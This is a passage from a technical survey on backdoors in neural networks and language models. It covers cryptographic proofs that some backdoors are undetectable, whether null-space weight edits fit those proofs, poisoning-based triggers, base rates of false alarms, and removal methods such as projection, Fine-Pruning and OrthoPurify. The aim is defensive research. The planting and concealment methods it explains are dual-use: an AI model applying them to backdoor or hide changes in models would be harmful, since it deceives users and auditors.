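Most of the failures described so far have practical causes, such as too few example models or a statistic computed on the wrong layer, and a better detector might overcome them. But cryptographers have proved that, for certain networks, whoever controls the training can plant a backdoor that no feasible detector will find. The proofs depend on exact assumptions about the network, the inspector and the honestly trained models used for comparison, and ordinary null-space edits violate most of them.

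### What "undetectable" means

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company can follow an honest training procedure or a malicious one that also produces a secret key. Anyone with the key can reverse the model's decision on a loan application by slightly altering the application. The backdoor is undetectable if the bank cannot tell which procedure produced its model.

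A detector's advantage measures how well it can tell:

|Pr(flags a backdoored model) − Pr(flags an honest model)|

This is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. A detector with zero advantage flags harmless models exactly as often as backdoored ones.

Whether a backdoor counts as undetectable depends on what the detector can inspect. With black-box access, the bank can only submit loan applications and read the decisions, while white-box access also lets it read every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a malicious trainer can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any model if secure digital signatures exist. Even if the bank could also query the original model, it could not find an application on which the two models disagree. But the method does not hide the change in the weights, so an inspector who reads them may well notice it.

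The definition also depends on how much computing the detector can do. Two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if every detector that runs in a feasible time has a negligible advantage. For example, suppose a program stretches a secret 100-digit number into a million digits that look random. A computer with unlimited time could try every possible secret, find the one that reproduces the digits and conclude that they are not random. If the program is good enough, no real computer could distinguish the digits from random ones.

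Two kinds of model are statistically indistinguishable if even a test with unlimited computing power can tell them apart hardly better than guessing. Suppose an observer sees ten tosses of a coin and has to decide whether it is fair or lands heads 50.1% of the time. If both are equally likely, the best possible rule is right only about 50.1% of the time. More computing would not help, because ten tosses contain hardly any information about the difference.

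The largest advantage that any detector could have is called the total variation distance between the two distributions. If this distance is ε, no detector's AUC can exceed

1/2 + ε − ε²/2

For a distance of 0.03, the limit is 0.53, barely better than guessing.

### Networks with one hidden layer

Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box result covers two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed during training. Training determines only how the network uses that layer's outputs. One kind applies a cosine in the hidden layer, and the other applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

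Goldwasser and colleagues consider a malicious trainer who runs the honest algorithm on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. They prove that no efficient detector can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even if it has the weights, the training data and the random numbers. This includes detectors that look for unusual singular values.

Both proofs rest on assumptions that most cryptographers accept but nobody has proved. The proof for the cosine network assumes that certain problems about short vectors in high-dimensional lattices are infeasible to solve, as does encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The proof for the ReLU network assumes that nobody can efficiently detect a slight excess of variance along an unknown direction with few nonzero entries, a problem known as sparse PCA. A detector that found either backdoor would also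 solve the corresponding problem.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept. They leave open whether these white-box backdoors could survive the usual training process, in which developers start from random weights and then train all of them.

### Deep networks and unlimited computing power

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a result for deeper networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be an m × n matrix of independent, normally distributed random numbers that training never changes, with m much smaller than n, so that the layer compresses its input. The later layers can be trained, but they must not stretch or shrink the differences between inputs too much. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightness values.

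This backdoor, unlike the trigger-based kind, lets the trainer change any input substantially while the output stays almost the same. For example, a system for comparing images would treat two different pictures as nearly identical.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between backdoored and honest models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. The two training procedures differ only in how they generate the first layer, and applying the same later steps to both, in training or inspection, cannot increase the distance between the distributions.

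Even an inspector with unlimited time to search all possible inputs could not prove tampering by finding a pair with suspiciously similar outputs, because honest networks of this kind contain such pairs too. Limits on computing matter only for the backdoor's usefulness. The trainer knows how to produce these pairs, and under standard assumptions about lattices nobody else can find one in a feasible time.

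The distance is small but not zero, and Bogdanov and colleagues give a simple test that comes close to the best possible. It measures the squared norm of the first layer, which is slightly lower on average in a backdoored model. If m is 1,000 and n is a million, the squared norm in an honest model averages one billion, with a standard deviation of about 45,000, and a strong backdoor lowers the average by about 1,000. With the best threshold, the test would flag 50.4% of backdoored models and 49.6% of honest ones.

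The guarantee is weaker for small networks. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on a model for small images of clothing, whose first layer was a 256 × 784 matrix. The same calculation suggests that the norm test would flag about 58% of backdoored models and 42% of models without a backdoor. That would be a poor detector, but its advantage over chance is far from negligible, and other tests might do better. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance for particular network sizes to future work.

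They also suggest a harmless use for the same hidden structure. Only the trainer can produce the matching inputs, so producing them could prove who trained the model. Even an inspector who found the structure would not know whether it was a backdoor or a mark of ownership.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad et al., 2026) extends the idea empirically to modern image models but does not fully prove white-box undetectability.

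### Whether the proofs cover null-space edits

The theorems compare two distributions of models. Honest training could have produced many different files, so a backdoored file only has to look like a typical one. But if someone edits a published checkpoint, the only honest file is the original. The total variation distance between the original and any different file is 1, the maximum, so an inspector who has the original can always detect the edit by subtracting one file from the other. Eggen and colleagues limit their claim to cases where the inspector has no clean model for comparison.

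Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that a backdoor in a pretrained image classifier can be computationally undetectable, but only when the backdoored model is compared with backdoor-free copies of the original that have random noise added to their weights. An inspector with the original checkpoint would see that both the noisy copy and the backdoored model had changed, but the theorem implies that the inspector could not efficiently tell which of the two contained the backdoor.

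In the proofs by Goldwasser and Bogdanov and their colleagues, whoever makes the suspect model also chooses the random numbers used to make it. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a client could prevent their white-box backdoors by supplying those numbers and requiring proof that the trainer used them, but that checking only the algorithm and the data would not be enough. Someone who edits another developer's finished model does not control the random numbers, because the original weights already exist and the editor can only add ΔW to them.

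The proofs also require the backdoored weights to follow almost the same distribution as honestly trained weights. Null-space editing is not designed to meet this requirement, because its constraint applies only to the model's outputs on clean inputs.

In the noise example, suppose an inspector without a reference correctly guesses the edit's input direction Pk and output direction r. The inspector multiplies the matrix by a unit vector along Pk and measures the output along r. In an unedited noise matrix, the result varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. The null-space edit of norm 2 shifts it by 2, or 100 standard deviations. Even an edit of norm 0.4, which is too small to produce an outlying singular value, shifts it by 20 standard deviations.

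An inspector who knows which directions to check can therefore find plenty of evidence in the file. In practice the inspector has to search for those directions, and trained weights contain strong directions of their own, which the noise example leaves out. The search may be difficult, but nobody has proved that it is infeasible for null-space edits. The spectral threshold shows only that the largest singular value will not reveal a small edit.

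The networks in these proofs also differ from those that fact editors change. Bogdanov and colleagues allow only the first layer to compress its input. The matrices that fact editors usually change also compress their input, but they are in the middle of the network, and training has changed them. Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer.

Null-space edits have no general guarantee against black-box detection either. In the tests on AlphaEdit, an inspector who compared only outputs could name many of the edited subjects. A well-chosen trigger could be much harder to find than a name, but the null-space constraint does not guarantee this.

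The theorems fit better if a model's developer edits it before its first release and never publishes the original. The inspector then has no original to compare against, and the developer controls the randomness. But the edited weights still do not follow an honest distribution, so the theorems do not show that the edit is undetectable.

### What the proofs rule out

The proofs rule out an efficient procedure that could reliably determine from the weights of any network whether it contains a backdoor, because a single family of undetectable backdoors is enough to make such a procedure fail. The computational results depend on hardness assumptions, but the result for the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study needs none and holds for any amount of computing power, as long as n is much larger than m.

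The same limits apply to finding triggers. As Khilar notes, an inspector who finds a candidate trigger can test it on the model, so a reliable method for finding triggers would also reliably detect backdoors.

The converse is false, because an inspector may know that a model has a backdoor and still be unable to activate it. Eggen and colleagues cite earlier work on language models in which no efficient procedure can find the trigger, even with full access to the weights, although the backdoor is not fully hidden. An exact comparison with a reference could reveal that someone had changed such a model, but the inspector might never learn which input activates the backdoor.

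The proofs do not show whether an inspector can detect a narrower class of changes, such as low-rank edits to a known checkpoint. They also do not show whether an inspector can detect backdoors in ordinary language models when developers train every layer.

### The opposing argument for poisoned data

Many backdoors come from training on poisoned examples. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that these backdoors cannot keep their triggers secret the way a cryptographic key can. Khilar cites this argument to explain why triggers can be read from fine-tuned weights despite the impossibility proofs.

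Kaneko considers the rule that decides which inputs trigger a backdoor. The rule can be as simple as the presence of one word, or it can cover unlimited inputs, such as all sentences in a certain style. Blocking known triggers does little against the second kind of rule, so a defender needs to reconstruct the rule itself.

The proof uses the fact that planting a rule through poisoned data requires training a model to learn it. The attacker labels some inputs as triggers and others as ordinary, then trains a model that responds correctly to new inputs of both kinds. A defender with an equally large labelled sample can run the same training procedure to get a model that also recognises triggers, with the same guarantee on its error rate. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker's training will fail.

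The theorem has several conditions:

- Information about the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned data. The attacker may choose the kind of inputs, but the training inputs have to come from the same distribution as the inputs used to test the backdoor.
- The random numbers, architecture and training settings do not depend on the rule.
- The defender knows the training procedure, has the full model and can see everything that enters it. The model does not consult an outside service to recognise triggers.
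- The defender has a representative sample of inputs with correct labels, including triggers.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The first experiment used lists of 16 numbers as inputs. An easy rule depended on the number at one secret position, while a hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. Other experiments used published backdoors that respond to sentence structure, writing style or patterns of word choice. The table shows how accurately the attacker's and defender's models recognised new triggers after training with 10,000 trigger examples; guessing would score 0.5. The first two rows give the range across the four models, and the other rows give averages.

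| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| All 16 positions | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Word choice | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Either the attacker and the defender both succeeded or both failed. With the hard rule, the attacker's models correctly classified 82% to 87% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised the examples without learning the rule.

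The last condition is the hardest to meet in an audit, because an inspector who has just received a checkpoint usually has no examples of its triggers. Kaneko tested a way to generate examples, using an existing search method to propose likely triggers and labelling them by the backdoored model's response. Each trigger rule required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most runs did not reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

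Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor. The defender in the proof does not use the suspect model's weights, since retraining on the labelled sample is enough. Khilar calls the results on fine-tuned models an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim, but the two are only loosely connected. Kaneko's theorem does not predict that Khilar's method will succeed, because Khilar's inspector reads the weights and has no trigger examples.

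The theorem also does not cover direct changes to the weights, because these let an attacker put information into the model without using labels. A null-space edit made with a formula such as AlphaEdit's is such a change. There is therefore no general proof that this kind of edit can stay hidden or that an inspector can reconstruct its trigger.

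## What a defender can do with an uncertain signal

Defenders have to act on weight tests that are sometimes wrong. How much a defender should trust an alarm depends on how rare backdoors are. A defender may also be able to remove an edit without first determining whether there is one.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a company hosts 10,000 checkpoints, 10 of which contain backdoors. The company's weight test detects 95% of backdoored models and flags 2% of harmless ones, close to the 2.2% that Bulut measured. The test will flag 9 or 10 backdoored models and about 200 harmless ones.

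If a fraction π of all models have backdoors, and the test has detection rate d and false-positive rate f, the share of flagged models that really have a backdoor is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this formula to the same test with different values of π.

| Models with backdoors | Flagged models that really have one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 32% |
| 1 in 10 | 84% |
| 1 in 2 | 98% |

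Many published test sets are about half backdoored. A detector that does very well on them could still be wrong about most of the models it flags in a real collection, where backdoors may be much rarer. If 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. Demonstrating a rate that low would take about 3,000 harmless test models, even if the detector flagged none of them. Bulut's main test had 320, and the benchmark that Yu and colleagues used had 382.

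The company learns more from a clean result. Only about 1 in 20,000 unflagged models would have a backdoor, provided that the test detects 95% of the backdoors in this collection.

The next step is to run a different kind of test on the 210 or so flagged models. Khilar cites a behavioural scanner that found 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives. If a second test had that detection rate and a 2% false-positive rate, it would leave about 8 backdoored models and 4 harmless ones, few enough for people to examine closely. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but both might wrongly flag a harmless model that was fine-tuned on an unusual subject.

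### Harmless updates with the same signature

A correctly identified null-space edit may still be harmless. Fact editors such as AlphaEdit leave the same evidence, as do some methods for continual learning, in which a model learns new tasks without forgetting old ones.

*Janus-LoRA* (2026) aims for an update that satisfies ΔWX = 0, where the columns of X are activations from earlier tasks. If an inspector uses those tasks as clean inputs, this is the condition for a null-space edit. The paper also measures how far an adapter violates the condition by calculating ‖ΔWX‖, which is the same quantity as the leakage.

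*SPACE-LoRA* (2026) finds the main directions of past activations from a matrix like C. After every training step, it projects the adapter so that it does not respond to those protected directions. The number of protected directions varies between matrices, depending on how sensitive the earlier tasks are to changes in each one. The adapter could therefore look strictly confined in one matrix and hardly confined in another, even if nobody intended to hide anything.

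Not every method with "null space" in its name would trigger an unused-subspace test. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds its approximate null space from the weights, without activations. It confines updates to directions that the matrix maps to nearly zero, but clean inputs may still use those directions.

Finding a working trigger does not prove malice either. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", which arise when a model learns a false shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut just like a planted trigger. And Tanveer's harmless fine-tune scored almost as high as the poisoned one. An inspector who finds a confined change, or even a trigger, should therefore ask the publisher what it is for before accusing anyone.

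### Removing an edit without finding it

If clean inputs do not use a subspace, a defender can delete the matrix's response to it. This means replacing W with W(I − P), where P is again the projection onto the unused input subspace. Clean activations satisfy PK₀ = 0, and a null-space edit satisfies ΔW = ΔWP. Since P² = P, it follows that

W(I − P)K₀ = WK₀ − WPK₀ = WK₀

(W + ΔW)(I − P) = W(I − P) + ΔW(P − P²) = W(I − P)

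The first line shows that clean outputs stay the same, and the second shows that the edit disappears. The defender does not need to know whether there was an edit, because the projection makes the edited and unedited matrices identical. If the projection is exact, clean activations entering later layers also stay the same, so the defender can apply it to every matrix.

In the three-dimensional example, the projection sets the third column to zero:

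```
W(I - P) = (W + ΔW)(I - P) = [ 2 0 0 ]
                             [ 0 1 0 ]
```

After the projection, the special activation (1, 0, 1) gives (2, 0). It gave (6, 0) with the edited matrix and (3, 0) with the original. The projection has removed the edit, but it has also erased whatever training had stored in that direction, so it has not restored the original matrix.

A defender who has the base model can avoid some of this loss by subtracting only ΔWP from the suspect's weights. This keeps the base model's response to unused directions and removes only what was added later. In the example, it restores the original matrix exactly.

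### What the projection can damage

The proof covers only the activations in K₀. A legitimate but rare input, such as a question in a language missing from the clean sample, may rely on directions that the sample does not use. The projection would then damage the model's answer, and tests on ordinary text would not show the damage.

The defender also has to estimate P, so some clean activity remains in the supposedly unused directions. Both the edit and its removal can therefore change clean outputs, but removal can change them much more because it deletes all of WP. In the 4,096 × 14,336 noise matrix, the part of W in 1,000 unused directions has a norm of about 40, twenty times that of the null-space edit. With a cut-off of 0.01, the bound on the typical change to a clean output is 0.2 for the edit and 4.0 for its removal, while an activation of length 10 produces an output of length about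 13. Subtracting only ΔWP reduces the bound for removal to about 0.6, if the legitimate fine-tuning has norm 20 and spreads evenly across directions.

AlphaEdit's default projector would work very badly here. It treats all but a few dozen of the 14,336 directions as unused, so W(I − P) would respond only to those few dozen. The deleted directions can together carry a lot of clean activity, even though each carries little.

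A stricter cut-off protects the model but lets more of the edit survive. Suppose the editor used P and the defender uses Q, which keeps only some of the directions in P. For the smallest null-space edit, the share of the intended output change that survives removal is

1 − ‖Qk‖² / ‖Pk‖²

If 25% of k's squared length lies in the editor's subspace but only 1% lies in the subspace the defender deletes from the model, 96% of the change survives.

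Small errors can also build up from layer to layer. *Understanding Calibration and Truncation Error Propagation in Training-Free Low-Rank Compression for LLMs* (Odema, De Micheli and colleagues, 2026) measured this in models compressed by replacing their matrices with low-rank ones. The error was the squared difference between activations before and after compression, divided by the activations' squared size. In Llama-3.2-3B, it was close to 0.01 at layer 5 and reached 0.27 at the last layer.

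Compressing this model by 15% with an existing method lowered its average score on five standard tests from 68.1 to 63.5, and compressing it by 30% lowered it to 55.5. These methods delete directions to reach a target size, so a defender who deleted only directions that normal inputs barely use should do less damage. Odema and colleagues reduced the loss slightly by compressing one layer at a time and recalculating the activations before compressing the next. Together with a correction for how much to compress each layer, this raised the score at 30% to 56.5. A defender could likewise recalculate activations between projections.

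### Fine-Pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg tried a simpler version of this idea in *Fine-Pruning* (2018). They recorded how active each unit in a network's last convolutional layer was on clean inputs, then deleted units, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs fell by more than 4%. Backdoor success rates dropped from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

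Deleting a unit has the same effect on the next layer as projecting out one coordinate axis. Pruning is therefore a special case of W(I − P) in which P can remove only whole units, so it can miss unused directions that combine several units. For example, if all clean activations are multiples of (2, 1), both units are active and pruning would keep them, even though the direction (1, −2) is unused.

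Liu and colleagues showed a related weakness with backdoors that used the same units as clean inputs. Pruning the speech network enough to suppress such a backdoor reduced the network's accuracy by 55%. They therefore added a second step, fine-tuning the pruned network on clean data. The table shows how often the original backdoors succeeded. For traffic signs, any wrong answer counted as a success.

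| Network | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 92% | 29% |

When the backdoors shared units with clean inputs, the combination reduced success to 0% for faces and speech and 37% for traffic signs.

Fine-tuning alone often fails because units that are inactive on clean data receive almost no gradient. For the same reason, plain gradient descent on clean inputs would leave a null-space edit unchanged. Adam or weight decay might weaken the edit, but a defender could not rely on that. Khilar found that even ordinary trained backdoors had an average success rate of 99% across 17 models after an epoch of clean fine-tuning.

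Later tests of pruning on newer models are less encouraging. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, adapted Fine-Pruning to a backdoored LoRA adapter with eight internal channels. Deleting the least active channel reduced the backdoor's success rate only from 60.4% to 49.2%. Deleting four channels reduced it to zero, but a defender would need examples of the trigger to know that four were enough.

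### Removing directions from newer models

Recent methods look for backdoor directions in the weight difference instead of deleting inactive units. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces OrthoPurify, which needs the pretrained weights and a few clean samples. It fine-tunes the pretrained weights on those samples for 2 to 16 steps to see which way a harmless update would move them. It then compares the strongest input directions of this update with those of the suspect model's update.

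For six kinds of backdoor in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, most of the suspect model's five strongest directions were within 30 degrees of the harmless ones, but one was more than 70 degrees away. OrthoPurify removes from ΔW any direction more than 50 degrees from the harmless ones, which brought the backdoors' success rates close to zero. It left at most 17% of the update's squared size along the backdoor directions, while Fine-Pruning and the other methods tested left at least 93%.

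OrthoPurify might remove a null-space edit too, since a harmless update on clean data would not use the edit's input direction. But the edit would have to be among the strongest directions of ΔW, which is doubtful after a large fine-tune. The method could also delete something useful if a legitimate update on an unfamiliar subject has a direction that the clean samples do not reproduce.

To remove backdoors from adapters, Fu and Gao add a phrase to some ordinary prompts, find the direction in which each adapted matrix's output changes most, and project that direction out of the adapter. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, this reduced the backdoor's success rate from 60.4% to zero. It worked even when the added phrases were polite endings such as "thank you" instead of triggers, because the adapter amplified many changes along the same strong direction. On Spark-X2.6-4B, the method reduced the success rate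 only from 17.5% to 16.2%.

The defender may not gain much from keeping such an adapter. The model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on harmless text was 23.3 with the purified adapter, compared with 24.6 when Fu and Gao switched the adapter off.

Purification had also left much of the backdoor in place. After one pass through five poisoned examples, the purified model followed the trigger every time, while the clean base model never did after the same training. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports a similar rebound, with average attack success rates returning to about 82% and 85% for two leading defense methods. Removing a null-space edit exactly should avoid this problem, because it makes the edited and unedited matrices identical and leaves nothing that could help the model relearn the edit.

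Harmful directions are harder to remove when they overlap with useful ones. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) finds that deleting a backdoor's direction also weakens a language model's refusals of harmful requests, so it modifies the deletion to protect refusal. When Fu and Gao applied this approach to their adapter and protected the main clean direction, the backdoor still worked on 27.5% of prompts. *Plato's Form* (2026) instead lets the defender shrink suspicious components of ΔW by a chosen amount, which makes removal less certain but preserves more of the model's usefulness.

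For a null-space edit, the defender can avoid much of this conflict by working on the input side, where the edit uses directions that clean inputs do not.

An inspector who has a suspected trigger may not need to change the weights. Khilar edited the early layers of 17 backdoored models to stop the models from responding to the token his method had recovered, and the average attack success rate fell from 100% to 14%. In a separate comparison on six models, the edit reduced the average success rate to 10%, while deleting the token from prompts reduced it to 5% and preserved slightly more accuracy. A filter that deletes the token is easy to remove if the suspicion proves wrong, but every service that runs the model has to apply it.

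### A proof of removal without detection

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that defenders can sometimes remove undetectable backdoors. They compare this to hand washing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

The starting point is an old method for correcting programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 10 but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To calculate 3 + 4, the user picks a random number, say 5, and uses the program to calculate 3 + 5 and 4 − 5. The answers are 8 and 9, and adding them with the program gives 7. All three calculations are correct about 61% of the time, so the user can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common answer, which is very unlikely to be wrong, without knowing which inputs the program gets wrong.

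Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to machine learning by querying a suspect model on random inputs and combining the answers. An attacker can corrupt the answer for one chosen input, but cannot corrupt the answers for most random inputs without making the model visibly inaccurate. The defender does not need to see the weights, so it does not matter how the attacker planted the backdoor.

The method requires the correct answers to have a known mathematical structure that links different inputs. The proofs cover tasks in which the answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. They also show that no such method can work for every possible task. Nobody knows a comparable structure for writing text, so the result does not yet give defenders of language models a usable tool.

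Like these methods, projection gives the same result whether or not the original contained an edit. It relies on an assumption about the edit rather than the task, namely that the whole edit lies within the estimated subspace.

### Has anyone tested removal on null-space edits?

No published study appears to have tested W(I − P), or subtracting ΔWP, on a null-space edit. The nearest evidence comes from Youssef and colleagues, who tried to reverse AlphaEdit edits by deleting top singular directions and only partly succeeded. They chose those directions without regard to whether clean inputs use them. Yin and colleagues tested two input filters and a prompt reminder against a null-space backdoor. These defenses reduced its success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 53.5% to between 10.6% and 14.5%, but Yin and colleagues did not try to remove the backdoor from the weights.

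A useful test would vary the defender's cut-off and measure how much of the edit survives and how much performance the model loses, including on languages and subjects absent from the clean sample. Until someone runs this test, we won't know how much removal by projection harms performance in practice, even though the theorem behind it is sound. Reese and colleagues similarly call removing backdoors without harming normal performance an unsolved problem, and warn that a defender cannot be certain a treated model is clean.

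### What signatures and tests each miss

The surest remedy is to replace the suspect model with a trusted copy, which requires knowing where the files came from. NVIDIA reports in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Google (2023) recommends supplementing signatures with provenance, a signed record of how a file was built and from what inputs. OpenSSF plans to let model signatures include details like training data sources and the hardware used.

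Provenance records and tests fail in different situations:

| Situation | Signature and provenance | Weight test | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the file after the publisher signs it | The signature check fails | Reveals the edit if the inspector has the original | Reveals the edit only if an input activates it |
| An insider edits the weights before the publisher signs them | The signature is valid, but a complete build record would include the extra step | Reveals the edit if an earlier checkpoint exists | Reveals the edit only if an input activates it |
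| The training data contains poisoned examples | Both can be valid, because the record lists the data without showing that it is poisoned | May detect the backdoor, but less reliably in large models | Reveals the backdoor only if an input contains the trigger |
| An engineer corrects a fact with a null-space edit | The record can explain the edit | May raise a false alarm | Can confirm that the new answer is correct |

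Checking provenance first can also make the other tests more informative. Suppose that 9,000 of the company's 10,000 checkpoints exactly match signed releases that it has examined and trusts, and that all 10 backdoored models are among the other 1,000. Running the weight test only on those 1,000 would produce about 20 false alarms instead of 200, and nearly a third of the flagged models would have a backdoor.
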